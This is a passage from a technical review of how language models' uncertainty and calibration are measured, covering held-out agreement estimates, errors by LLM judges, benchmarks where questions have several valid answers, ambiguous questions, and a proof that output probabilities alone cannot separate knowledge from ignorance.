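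A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B better isolates the effect of the training method. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were both trained with log loss. They had lower errors than a third version, which was fine-tuned and then trained with direct preference optimisation, a common substitute for reinforcement learning that trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

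With chain of thought, base models were underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but its lead was often small. If six of ten attempts reach the right total and the other four make different mistakes, the confidence is 0.6 even though the prediction is correct. A model can therefore be underconfident even when a question has only one valid answer.

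To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers trained a small add-on module to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone, using five sizes of Qwen2.5 and three answer styles on GSM8K. The original model tended to be well calibrated where the module predicted well, and most of the poor predictions came from chain-of-thought runs. This supports the conjecture, but the test covered only 15 cases from one model family. The results for tuned models and chains of thought are weaker evidence, because good calibration in those models would also have been consistent with the theory.

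### Choosing and scoring an answer on the same samples

Most people use tuned models, and companies often do not disclose these models' token probabilities. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Sem-ECE, which computes ECE from the frequencies of meaning classes and needs only the text of sampled answers. The paper also corrects a bias that arises because the usual procedure uses the same samples to choose the most common answer and to measure how common it is.

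Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. If we draw five samples, the more frequent answer in the sample has an average share of 70%. This is higher than 60% because chance often pushes one answer above its true frequency, and the program picks whichever answer is ahead. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the prize.

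The remedy is to choose the answer on one set of samples, $N$, and measure its frequency on another, $E$:

$$\hat{c}_1 = \max_k \hat{\pi}_N(k) \qquad \hat{c}_2 = \hat{\pi}_E(\hat{z}_N)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is a class's share of the samples and $\hat{z}_N$ is the most common class in $N$. The held-out estimate $\hat{c}_2$ is right on average for the answer the program chose, but that may not be the model's most likely answer. In the example, the program chooses the less likely answer 32% of the time when it uses five samples, so the held-out estimate averages 0.54. The true figure is 0.60, so on average the first estimate is too high by 0.10 and the held-out estimate is too low by 0.06.

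Both biases vanish as the number of samples grows, very quickly when one answer is far ahead. Wang and colleagues prove that when the top two answers are close and the model is overconfident, the held-out estimate gives the lower ECE. But a lower ECE is not always more accurate. With 50 samples and nearly all the probability on two answers, the held-out ECE is closer to its true value only if the top answer leads by less than about 9 percentage points. For somewhat larger leads, it is lower because the downward bias offsets some of the model's overconfidence.

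The experiment covered five commercial models from early 2026 on SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions in many fields) and PopQA (questions about obscure people and things). Each model answered every question 50 times, and GPT-5.4 grouped the answers. The held-out estimate is an average over ten random splits into two halves. The table compares the ECE of this estimate with that of the model's stated confidence.

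| Model | SimpleQA, stated | SimpleQA, held-out | Last Exam, stated | Last Exam, held-out | PopQA, stated | PopQA, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Large | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

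The held-out ECE was below the same-sample ECE in all 15 cases, but only by 0.006 to 0.020, and it still ranged from 0.17 to 0.67. Held-out agreement beat stated confidence in 12 cases, although the comparison may be somewhat unfair to stated confidence, because the researchers counted any figure they could not read as 100%. On SimpleQA, Claude's most common answer had an average share of 0.84 but an accuracy of only 0.48. Claude often repeated the same wrong answer, which splitting the samples cannot correct.

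### Calibration when several answers are valid

Both methods define confidence as the share of a single class, so both leave the gap of $1 - 1/N$ between accuracy and confidence when a model spreads its answers evenly over $N$ valid ones. By Nakkiran and colleagues' definition, the model that names each of Jupiter's four large moons equally often is perfectly calibrated against one random reference, but badly underconfident if the examiner accepts any of the four. If the theory is correct, a well-trained base model will therefore be underconfident in this way whenever its training text varies among valid answers.

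The theorem holds for any collapsing function, so in principle $B$ could merge all four moons into one class of valid answers. But this would require a program that can already identify valid answers, and such a program could mark the answers directly.

Sem-ECE's correction makes the underconfidence worse. With ten samples of the moon question, the most common moon has an average share of 0.42, while the held-out estimate averages 0.25, the true share. On a set of such questions, with every valid answer accepted, the same-sample ECE would be 0.58 and the held-out ECE 0.75. This does not contradict Wang and colleagues' proof, which assumes an overconfident model. But the ranking of the two estimators can reverse when a dataset contains many questions with several valid answers.

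*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found agreement the most reliable of the methods it tested on long scientific questions. The paper also identifies three conditions that undermine agreement: errors that the model repeats, questions with several valid interpretations, and mistakes in grouping answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues built a benchmark for questions with several correct answers, but they still compute consistency in the usual way, as the share of samples that match one answer.

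### How programs mark answers

The accuracy side of calibration depends on the marking. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a listed reference after a program has removed capitals, punctuation and articles. Word overlap gives partial credit, usually through the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer} + \text{words in the reference}}$$

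*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) gives the example of a model that answers "The Mona Lisa was painted by Leonardo" when asked who painted it. Word-overlap F1, which ignores "the", scores this answer only 0.22 against the reference "Leonardo da Vinci", but would score the wrong answer "Leonardo DiCaprio" 0.40. Searching the answer for the reference string can accept a wrong answer, such as one that credits *The Great Gatsby* to both Ernest Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald.

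*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* compared exact match with human judgement on 301 questions based on Google searches. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, tended to answer in long statements, and its accuracy was 12.6% by exact match but 71.4% by human judgement. If its average confidence had been 0.7, exact match would have made a nearly calibrated model look overconfident by 57 percentage points. When the study's 12 systems were ranked by exact match, the rank correlation with human judgement was only 0.23, compared with 0.37 for F1 and 0.75 for InstructGPT as a judge.

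More than half of the wrongly rejected answers meant the same as a reference, so better comparison would recover them. Others were valid answers missing from the list. For example, "Jicheng" and "Peking" are both correct former names of Beijing, but the dataset did not list "Jicheng". The two human annotators also disagreed on 13.6% of answers, mostly on questions that were ambiguous, depended on the date or asked for an item from a list, such as who dies in a certain film.

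An incomplete list has a predictable effect on calibration. Suppose a question has $N$ valid answers, the dataset lists $L$ of them, and the model gives all $N$ equally often. Its confidence is $1/N$ and its measured accuracy is $L/N$, so it looks underconfident by

$$\frac{L-1}{N}$$

For the four moons, the gap is 0 with one reference, 0.25 with two, 0.50 with three and 0.75 with all four. The model appears worse calibrated as the reference list becomes more complete, so two datasets can give different calibration results for the same model just because one team of annotators was more thorough.

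A language model used as a judge can recognise rewordings, but whether it accepts an unlisted answer depends on its instructions. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a judge that must compare each answer with the references and ignore its own knowledge. A judge that follows these instructions should reject "Io" when the list contains only "Ganymede". The InstructGPT judge also received a reference answer, but its prompt only told it to decide whether the candidate was correct. It could therefore use its own knowledge of Beijing, but it also risked accepting plausible falsehoods. It accepted 30 of 47 answers containing claims that the annotators could not trace to a source, while GPT-4 accepted nine.

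### What judge errors do to the results

Judges do fairly well on short answers. In the paper with the strict judge, a human audit of 100 answers disagreed with the judge in fewer than 6% of cases. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, collected human marks for 450 answers and found that judges agreed with people better than word overlap did. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a small check by one of its authors, which found both judges and word overlap adequate for short answers but much less dependable for long ones.

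Even a fairly good judge distorts calibration. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two rates: the share $q_1$ of correct answers that it accepts and the share $q_0$ of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the expected measured accuracy is

$$(q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$, the judge overstates accuracies below 0.75 and understates those above it. Applied to a perfectly calibrated model with equal numbers of answers at three levels of confidence, it gives:

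| Confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.42 | Underconfident by 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | Underconfident by 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | Overconfident by 0.08 |

The ECE is 0.13, all of it caused by the judge's errors. Solving the formula for $\theta$ removes the bias, but someone must mark a sample by hand to estimate the two rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 hand-marked answers are enough to estimate overall accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. Correcting each confidence level separately would take more marked answers, because a judge may make more mistakes on the hard questions where confidence is low.

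Errors in marking answers as correct or incorrect pull AUROC toward 0.5 when they are unrelated to the uncertainty measure. Santilli and colleagues prove that errors related to the measure can bias comparisons in favour of one measure over another, and they found that answer length can cause such errors. Common overlap scores penalise long answers, and sequence probability falls with every extra token, so the two agree for reasons unrelated to correctness. Answer length alone performed well as an uncertainty measure when answers were marked using overlap scores, but it came last when judges marked them.

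The number of valid answers can have the same effect. For example, a model might answer every question correctly. Half of the questions have one valid answer, which the model always gives, and half have four, which it gives equally often. Agreement assigns a confidence of 1 to the first half and 0.25 to the second. If the dataset lists one random valid answer per question as the reference, the examiner wrongly rejects three quarters of the answers in the second half. Agreement then has an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting errors, although the model made none. Santilli and colleagues could not have observed this effect because they tested only datasets with one answer per question.

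The choice of marking method also leaves room for selective reporting. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, averaged the results of several judges and then looked for the marking method that most favoured each uncertainty measure. Perplexity, which is based on length-corrected probability, ranked among the top three measures in 12.5% of tests under the average and in 44% under the marking that favoured it most. Using four judges instead of one roughly halved the random variation in the scores. More judges would not help with valid answers missing from the reference list if they all followed that list.

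Xia and colleagues propose three tests that don't require marking answers right or wrong. Confidence should stay the same when only the wording of the prompt changes (robustness) or only the wording of the answer changes (stability), and it should change when the answer's meaning changes (sensitivity). They recommend such tests for ambiguous questions, where correctness is hard to judge. But the sensitivity test assumes that answers with different meanings probably have different chances of being right. If Io and Europa are both correct answers, a method that rightly gave them the same high confidence would get the worst possible sensitivity score, 0.

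## What happens when the correct answers differ in meaning

If someone asks which over-the-counter drug to take for a headache, acetaminophen (also called paracetamol) and ibuprofen are both correct. They are different drugs, so a program that groups answers by meaning should keep them apart. Wang, Ni and colleagues compare this question with one about the active ingredient in the painkiller Tylenol, where only acetaminophen is correct. In their example, a model answers each question 20 times and is right 18 times.

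| | Tylenol question | Headache question |
|---|---|---|
| Samples naming acetaminophen | 18 | 6 |
| Samples naming ibuprofen | 0 | 12 |
| Wrong samples | 2 | 2 |
| Confidence in acetaminophen | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.33 | 0.90 |

The entropies are correct if the two wrong samples give the same answer. Scoring ibuprofen, the more common answer, would raise the confidence on the headache question to 0.6, which is still too low for an answer that is certainly correct. The headache question has a higher entropy than the Tylenol question only because the samples are split between two correct drugs. That choice has an entropy of 0.64 and arises in 90% of the samples, so it adds 0.57 to the Tylenol question's entropy of 0.33.

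A model that doesn't know the answer can produce the same scores, as with the treaty dates and the desert animals. If it answered the Tylenol question with acetaminophen six times, ibuprofen 12 times and aspirin twice, it would be right only 30% of the time.

### Questions with one, two, four or six correct answers

Wang and colleagues built MACE to measure the effect on real models. It is a benchmark of 12,000 questions that each have exactly one, two, four or six valid answers. The questions cover award winners, holders of political office, administrative regions, kinds of number, rivers and languages, and each subject has 500 questions for each number of answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award between two given years. Widening the range adds valid answers without changing the rest of the wording. Questions about rivers or languages can name up to three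 of them, and any country that fits at least one is a valid answer.

To avoid incomplete answer lists, Wang and colleagues took most of their facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept only well-known entries whose records looked complete. For example, an award needed an unbroken record with one winner per year, and a river could flow through at most six countries. These filters removed 92.4% of the entries. Ten experts checked the rest, added missing answers and removed another 19% of entries. A program computed the answer lists for the number questions, such as naming a prime within a given range. As a result, MACE covers only neatly recorded facts in formulaic wording.

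Wang and colleagues tested nine models: two Llama 3.1 models, four Qwen2.5 models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They applied up to 15 measures to each model, drawing 20 samples per question for the measures that need them. GPT-4o marked the answers against the full lists. The table shows average accuracy and confidence for Llama 3.1 70B. To put semantic entropy $H$ on the same scale, Wang and colleagues converted it to $e^{-H}$. This would turn the entropies of 0.33 and 0.90 in the headache example into 0.72 and 0.41.

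| Number of valid answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.480 | 0.554 | 0.599 | 0.617 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.513 | 0.489 | 0.402 | 0.359 |
| Semantic entropy, converted | 0.608 | 0.579 | 0.497 | 0.452 |
| Length-corrected probability | 0.776 | 0.764 | 0.730 | 0.710 |
| Self-judgement | 0.792 | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.754 |
| Stated confidence | 0.948 | 0.947 | 0.931 | 0.923 |

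Accuracy rises with the number of valid answers because the model has more ways to be right, while agreement falls. Agreement is 3 percentage points above accuracy on questions with one valid answer and 26 points below it on questions with six. The model does not divide its correct answers equally among the six. If it did, each would have a share of only about 0.10.

The length-corrected probability of a single answer also falls, even though it involves no comparison between samples. This happens because the model splits its probability among the first tokens of the valid answers. For example, Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, so a model that has learned both names has to divide its probability between "Martin" and "Frederick" when asked for one winner. Wang and colleagues found that the entropy over the 20 most likely first tokens rose from 1.22 on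 questions with one answer to 1.68 on questions with six.

Self-judgement changes less, because a model can check whether Perl won the prize without choosing between him and Reines. A stable score can still be poorly calibrated, though. Stated confidence barely changes, but it exceeds accuracy by 47 points when a question has one valid answer and by 31 points when it has six, and the gap narrows only because the questions get easier.

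Ranking degrades less than calibration. The next table compares AUROC on single-answer questions and on an equal mixture of all four kinds of question, again for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Measure | Single-answer questions | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Length-corrected probability | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Self-judgement | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.56 |

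Wang and colleagues' claim that nearly all methods collapse on mixed questions is fair for the 26-point gap between accuracy and agreement, but too strong for the loss in AUROC. Agreement still ranked the mixed answers better than any of the other 14 measures, and their proposed remedy, which adds up the probabilities of all sampled answers, raised the AUROC only to 0.77. The best measure also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5 32B, self-judgement scored 0.77 on mixed questions and agreement scored 0.71.

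### Whether larger models suffer more

Agreement fell more sharply in larger models than in smaller ones from the same family. Wang and colleagues did not report AUROC for all questions and measures on the commercial models, so the last two columns cover only the Llama and Qwen models.

| Model | Agreement, one valid answer | Agreement, six valid answers | Fall | AUROC, single-answer | AUROC, mixture |
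|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.360 | 0.304 | 0.056 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.513 | 0.359 | 0.154 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.531 | 0.519 | 0.012 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.654 | 0.598 | 0.056 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.601 | 0.565 | 0.036 | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.701 | 0.526 | 0.175 | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.811 | 0.732 | 0.079 | | |

Across model families, size explains little of the drop in agreement. Agreement fell as much in Qwen2.5 72B as in Llama 3.1 8B, and it fell half as much in DeepSeek-V3, a very large model, as in Llama 3.1 70B. A larger drop in agreement also did not mean a larger drop in ranking performance (AUROC). The two Llama models had about the same drop in AUROC, and Qwen2.5 72B had a slightly smaller one than Qwen2.5 7B.

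Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned more of the valid answers and therefore alternate among more of them. A small model that has learned only one winner of a prize will output that name every time, however many other winners there are. To test this, they counted the meaning classes to which each model assigned more than negligible probability, a measure they called knowledge coverage. Larger models had higher coverage, and the gap grew with the number of valid answers.

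The count includes wrong answers, so it measures how widely a model spreads its answers more than how many correct answers it can give. A model with many frequent answers will usually have low agreement, whether or not those answers are correct. Even so, the link was weak or reversed in some models. On questions with six valid answers, the rank correlation between agreement and coverage was −0.68 for GPT-4o, −0.06 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.37 for Llama 3.1 8B. The explanation is plausible, but counting only correct answers would test it more directly.

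### Asking for all the answers at once

Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in an earlier paper, *MAQA*, which found that entropy and agreement still help to predict errors on questions with several correct answers. Their dataset has 2,042 questions: 642 on general knowledge, 400 on mathematics and 1,000 on common sense. One knowledge question asks for the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. Each common-sense question lists 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions and asks which have the answer yes.

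Yang and colleagues compared these with single-answer questions of the same three kinds. They measured entropy on six open models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Qwen1.5 7B and 72B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B). They measured agreement on Llama 3 8B, Qwen1.5 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Task | Entropy, one answer | Entropy, several answers | Agreement, one answer | Agreement, several answers |
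|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Common sense | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

On MAQA, agreement lost almost nothing, whereas on MACE it lost 2 to 5 points on every model with reported figures. This is probably because in MAQA the model must give all the answers in one response. A model that can name Jupiter's four large moons will list the same four on every run. If it has to name one of them and chooses at random, two runs agree only a quarter of the time. When the question calls for all four, the full list is the only correct answer, so the one-correct-label assumption holds again, with lists as the labels.

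Yang and colleagues also marked responses leniently in the agreement tests. They counted a response as correct if more than half of its answers were right, because requiring every answer to be right left too few correct responses. A list with three right names and two wrong ones passes, as does a response that names only Ganymede and omits the other three moons. The AUROC of 0.79 therefore shows how well agreement detects responses in which at least half the answers are wrong, but not how well it detects a single error in a mostly correct list or a missing answer.

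For entropy, Yang and colleagues scored each answer in the list separately, using the probabilities of its first token. The list format reduces the effect of free choice on this measure too. Suppose a model lists the four moons in random order and each name starts with a different token. The first name has an entropy of log 4, or 1.39. Fewer moons remain to choose from after each name, so the next three have entropies of 1.10, 0.69 and 0, and the average over all four is 0.79. A model that always lists the moons in the same order would have an entropy of 0 for every name.

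A test with Llama 3 8B fits this account. Yang and colleagues told the model to list its most probable and common answers first, making the order less arbitrary. On 50 questions with more than ten answers each, such as naming the members of the Commonwealth, entropy's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.79. On the other knowledge questions, which average 4.5 answers each, it rose only from 0.73 to 0.75.

MAQA also provides direct evidence that valid answers split probability among themselves. As the number of valid answers to a knowledge question grew, the highest first-token probability fell, while the total for the five likeliest tokens stayed about the same. The format also did not prevent a drop in AUROC for every model when question types were mixed. GPT-4's agreement had an AUROC of 0.71 on a mixture of single-answer and several-answer knowledge questions, compared with 0.79 and 0.77 on the two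 kinds separately. A pooled AUROC can fall below both separate values when the same agreement score corresponds to different chances of being correct on the two kinds of question.

### The same facts as three kinds of question

Goloburda and colleagues rewrote knowledge questions from MAQA, turning each into three questions about the same subject that need only one answer. The first has several valid answers, the second has a single answer that the model may or may not know, and the third is ambiguous. For India's officially recognised languages, for example, the first can ask for any one of them, the second for the one spoken mainly in the Jammu region (Dogri), and the third for the one spoken mainly "in that region", without saying which region.

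GPT-5 drafted the questions and annotators checked them, using web searches to verify the single-answer facts. The ambiguous versions needed the most work. GPT-5 often removed so much context that only "Who said that?" remained, and the annotators edited 218 of 592 drafts and rejected 26. The finished dataset has 539 triplets, or 1,617 questions.

The study scores measures with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). A system rejects its answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, while the experimenter tracks the accuracy of the rest. The area under that curve is compared with the areas for random and perfect rejection:

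$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{measure}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection 1. Goloburda and colleagues stop the curve once the system has rejected 75% of the answers.

The experiments tested 16 uncertainty measures on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 graded the responses. For questions with several valid answers, it accepted any listed answer. For ambiguous questions, it accepted only a response that asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. The table shows the average PRR for some of the measures. CoCoA multiplies a token-based uncertainty score by the answer's average dissimilarity to the other samples. The token-based score used here is the average token entropy.

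| Measure | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer + ambiguous | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over strings | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 | 0.392 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| CoCoA | 0.605 | 0.413 | 0.453 | 0.400 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

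Every measure did worse when the uncertainty came from more than missing knowledge. Semantic density scored highest on single-answer questions, but its score fell by 0.25 when several answers were valid. A correct answer's density falls whenever the model also assigns probability to other correct answers. On questions with several valid answers, semantic entropy beat entropy over strings by only 0.004, so grouping answers by meaning added almost nothing.

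No family of measures was consistently best on the full mixture. On Llama 3.1 8B, the consistency-based EigV scored highest at 0.546, just ahead of semantic entropy at 0.544. Semantic entropy scored highest on Gemma 3 12B, at 0.386, and CoCoA scored highest on Qwen2.5 14B, at 0.416.

Results differ greatly between the weaker and stronger models, which the averages don't show. Combining the five-model averages with the results for the three smaller models gives the following figures for Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 together.

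| Measure | Three smaller models, one valid answer | Three smaller models, several | Two stronger models, one valid answer | Two stronger models, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| EigV | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Semantic density | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Stated confidence | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Having several valid answers barely lowered the scores of semantic entropy and EigV on the smaller models, and on Llama 3.1 8B semantic entropy's score rose from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of the average loss comes from the two stronger models, which would fit the idea that models with more knowledge spread their answers over more valid options.

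Marking errors may also account for some of it. The stronger models made few errors on these questions, 83 out of 539 for Llama 3.3 70B and 44 for GPT-4.1, so a few wrongly rejected answers could change the result. Both models were also less accurate when several answers were valid than when only one was. Llama fell from 88.5% to 84.6% and GPT-4.1 from 94.8% to 91.8%, while the smaller models gained 6 to 8 points. If the lists lack some valid answers, the models that know the most are the most likely to give them. The marking rule also rejects a response that names several items if any of them is not on the list. The drop in accuracy could also have a cause other than marking. The single-answer versions contain an extra clue, such as the Jammu region, which may make them easier for a model that knows the facts.

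### Ambiguous questions

Ambiguous questions can make a model look too certain, which is the opposite of the effect of several valid answers. The five models in the triplet study usually picked one interpretation and answered it. They asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions, and three never asked. In Goloburda and colleagues' plot of the scores for Gemma 3 12B, uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on questions the model had answered wrongly. A threshold strict enough to flag the ambiguous questions would therefore also reject many correct answers, especially on questions with several valid answers.

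Stated confidence worked better with ambiguity on some models. With Qwen2.5 14B, it had a PRR of 0.53 on the mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions, compared with 0.44 for CoCoA. The model seldom asked for clarification, but it often stated lower confidence after answering an unclear question.

These results depend on treating clarification as the only correct response. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) instead count as correct any answer that fits a recorded interpretation. One question, from the dataset AmbigQA, asks for the most common type of rock in the Earth's crust. Granite is correct for the continents, and mafic rock, a dark, iron-rich kind, is correct for the ocean floor. Under this rule, a model that alternates between the two looks uncertain but makes no error, as with the headache drugs.

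Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested six measures, including semantic entropy and CoCoA, and found that they predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on questions with several plausible answers. The error rate rose clearly with semantic entropy for questions with little ambiguity, but for highly ambiguous questions it was similar whether the entropy was low or high. Ambiguity also affects datasets that researchers treat as having one answer per question. In TriviaQA, about 16% of questions are ambiguous, according to the study.

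Yang and colleagues had found a smaller effect with Llama 3 8B. On AmbigQA, entropy's AUROC fell from 0.79 for questions with one recorded answer to 0.76 for ambiguous ones, whereas on the knowledge questions in MAQA it fell from 0.81 to 0.70. Agreement's AUROC stayed at 0.82. They had asked for every answer at once here too, but the model tended to interpret an ambiguous question in only one way and list similar answers.

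In the newer ambiguity study, the models Staliūnaitė and colleagues tested include Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and versions of both that researchers had tuned to give more varied answers. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, but they turned this off. Goloburda and colleagues also left out reasoning models, and MACE does not cover them, so we can't learn from these experiments whether reasoning models spread their answers as widely as the models tested when several answers are correct.

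## Why the output distribution alone cannot reveal ignorance

In the experiments on MACE and the question triplets, uncertainty measures worked less well when several answers were valid. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that no formula that uses only the output distribution can fully solve this problem, because a well-informed model and an ignorant one can give exactly the same probabilities. How much this matters in practice depends on what counts as ignorance, and the paper's definition is open to dispute.

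### Ignorance as distance from the true answers

Suppose the valid answers to a question occur with frequencies $p^*$, the true answer distribution, and a model gives each answer with probability $p$ once rewordings are grouped. The model's average log loss on answers drawn from $p^*$ is called the cross-entropy, and it has two parts:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y) = H(p^*) + \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) \qquad \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

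The first part is the entropy of the true answers, which Tomov and colleagues treat as the aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if $p$ equals $p^*$ and positive otherwise. They treat this as the epistemic uncertainty, assuming that the model could in principle learn $p^*$ exactly.

One of their questions asks for a princess in the film *Frozen*. They found 188 Wikipedia passages that support the answer Elsa and 91 that support Anna, so $p^*$ is (0.67, 0.33). A model that names each princess half the time has a cross-entropy of 0.69, of which 0.63 is aleatoric and 0.06 epistemic.

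The standard formula for ensembles needs no knowledge of the truth because it compares candidate models with each other. The cross-entropy formula compares one model with the truth, so researchers can't use it on a question whose answers are unknown. It is meant to give them a target for checking measures such as semantic entropy.

### What entropy shows when one answer is correct

If only the answer $y^*$ is correct, $p^*$ gives it probability 1. The aleatoric part is then 0 and the epistemic part is $-\log p(y^*)$, which depends only on how much probability the model gives the correct answer.

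High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because a model that spreads its probability widely cannot give much of it to any one answer. For $K$ possible answers and a top probability of $\alpha$, the entropy is largest when the other answers share the rest equally:

$$H_{\max}(\alpha) = -\alpha \log \alpha - (1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{K-1}$$

Setting this equal to an observed entropy $\delta$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives the highest probability, $\alpha_\delta$, that any answer can have. The correct answer's probability cannot exceed $\alpha_\delta$, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\log \alpha_\delta$. With four possible answers and an entropy of 1.0, no answer can have a probability above 0.67, and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.40. This bound always holds, but it gets weaker as the number of possible answers grows. With 100 possible answers and the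 same entropy, an answer can have a probability as high as 0.87, and the epistemic uncertainty may be as low as 0.14.

Low entropy does not guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because a model can be confidently wrong, as when it names Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample. Tomov and colleagues bound how often this can happen. When the entropy is at most 0.325, one answer has a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is correct, the epistemic uncertainty is at most $-\log 0.9$, or 0.11. If it is wrong, the correct answer has a probability of at most 0.1, and the epistemic uncertainty is at least 2.30.

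With one correct answer, epistemic uncertainty is the same as log loss, so each confident error adds at least 2.30 to the total loss. A model with a low average loss can therefore make only a few. If $\bar{L}$ is the average loss and $P_c$ the share of questions with entropy that low, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{low entropy}) \le \frac{\bar{L}}{2.30 \times P_c}$$

For a model with an average loss of 0.3 and low entropy on 80% of questions, at most 16% of the low-entropy answers are wrong. For a model with an average loss of 1.0 and low entropy on 40% of questions, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't limit how many of the low-entropy answers are wrong. Low entropy is therefore reassuring only if the model is already known to do well on questions of that kind.

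### The same probabilities with and without knowledge

Both arguments fail if $p^*$ can be any distribution. For any output distribution $p$ over $K$ answers, Tomov and colleagues construct two possible truths:

1. The true distribution equals $p$. The divergence is 0.
2. The only correct answer is the one that the model considers least likely. The smallest of $K$ probabilities is at most $1/K$, so the divergence is at least $\log K$.

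Suppose a model outputs "Elsa" in half its samples and "Anna" in the other half. If the question is to name a princess in *Frozen*, and both names are equally common answers, the epistemic uncertainty is 0. If the question is which sister has ice powers, only Elsa is correct and the epistemic uncertainty is log 2, or 0.69. The output distribution is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so its entropy, its highest probability and anything else calculated from it are also the same.

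With one correct answer, epistemic uncertainty must lie between $-\log p_{\max}$ and $-\log p_{\min}$, where $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are the model's highest and lowest probabilities. Allowing any true answer distribution $p^*$ lowers the lower limit to 0 and leaves the upper limit unchanged, so high entropy no longer guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. This result shows what is possible for a given output, not how often it happens. A measure could still work well on questions where models seldom spread their answers for reasons other than ignorance, but only an experiment can show whether real questions are like that.

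Aleatoric uncertainty would not be a problem if we knew how large it was. For example, if we knew that a question had exactly two valid answers, equally common, an output of (0.5, 0.5) would have an epistemic uncertainty of 0, and one of (0.99, 0.01) would have 1.61. Low entropy would then be a sign of high epistemic uncertainty, whereas high entropy is the sign when a question has one correct answer.

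### Why disagreement between models has the same weakness

An ensemble seems to offer more information, because it shows how much several models disagree. Rearranging the standard formula shows that this disagreement, the mutual information, cannot exceed the entropy of the models' average prediction $\bar{p}$:

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p_\theta)\bigr] \le H(\bar{p})$$

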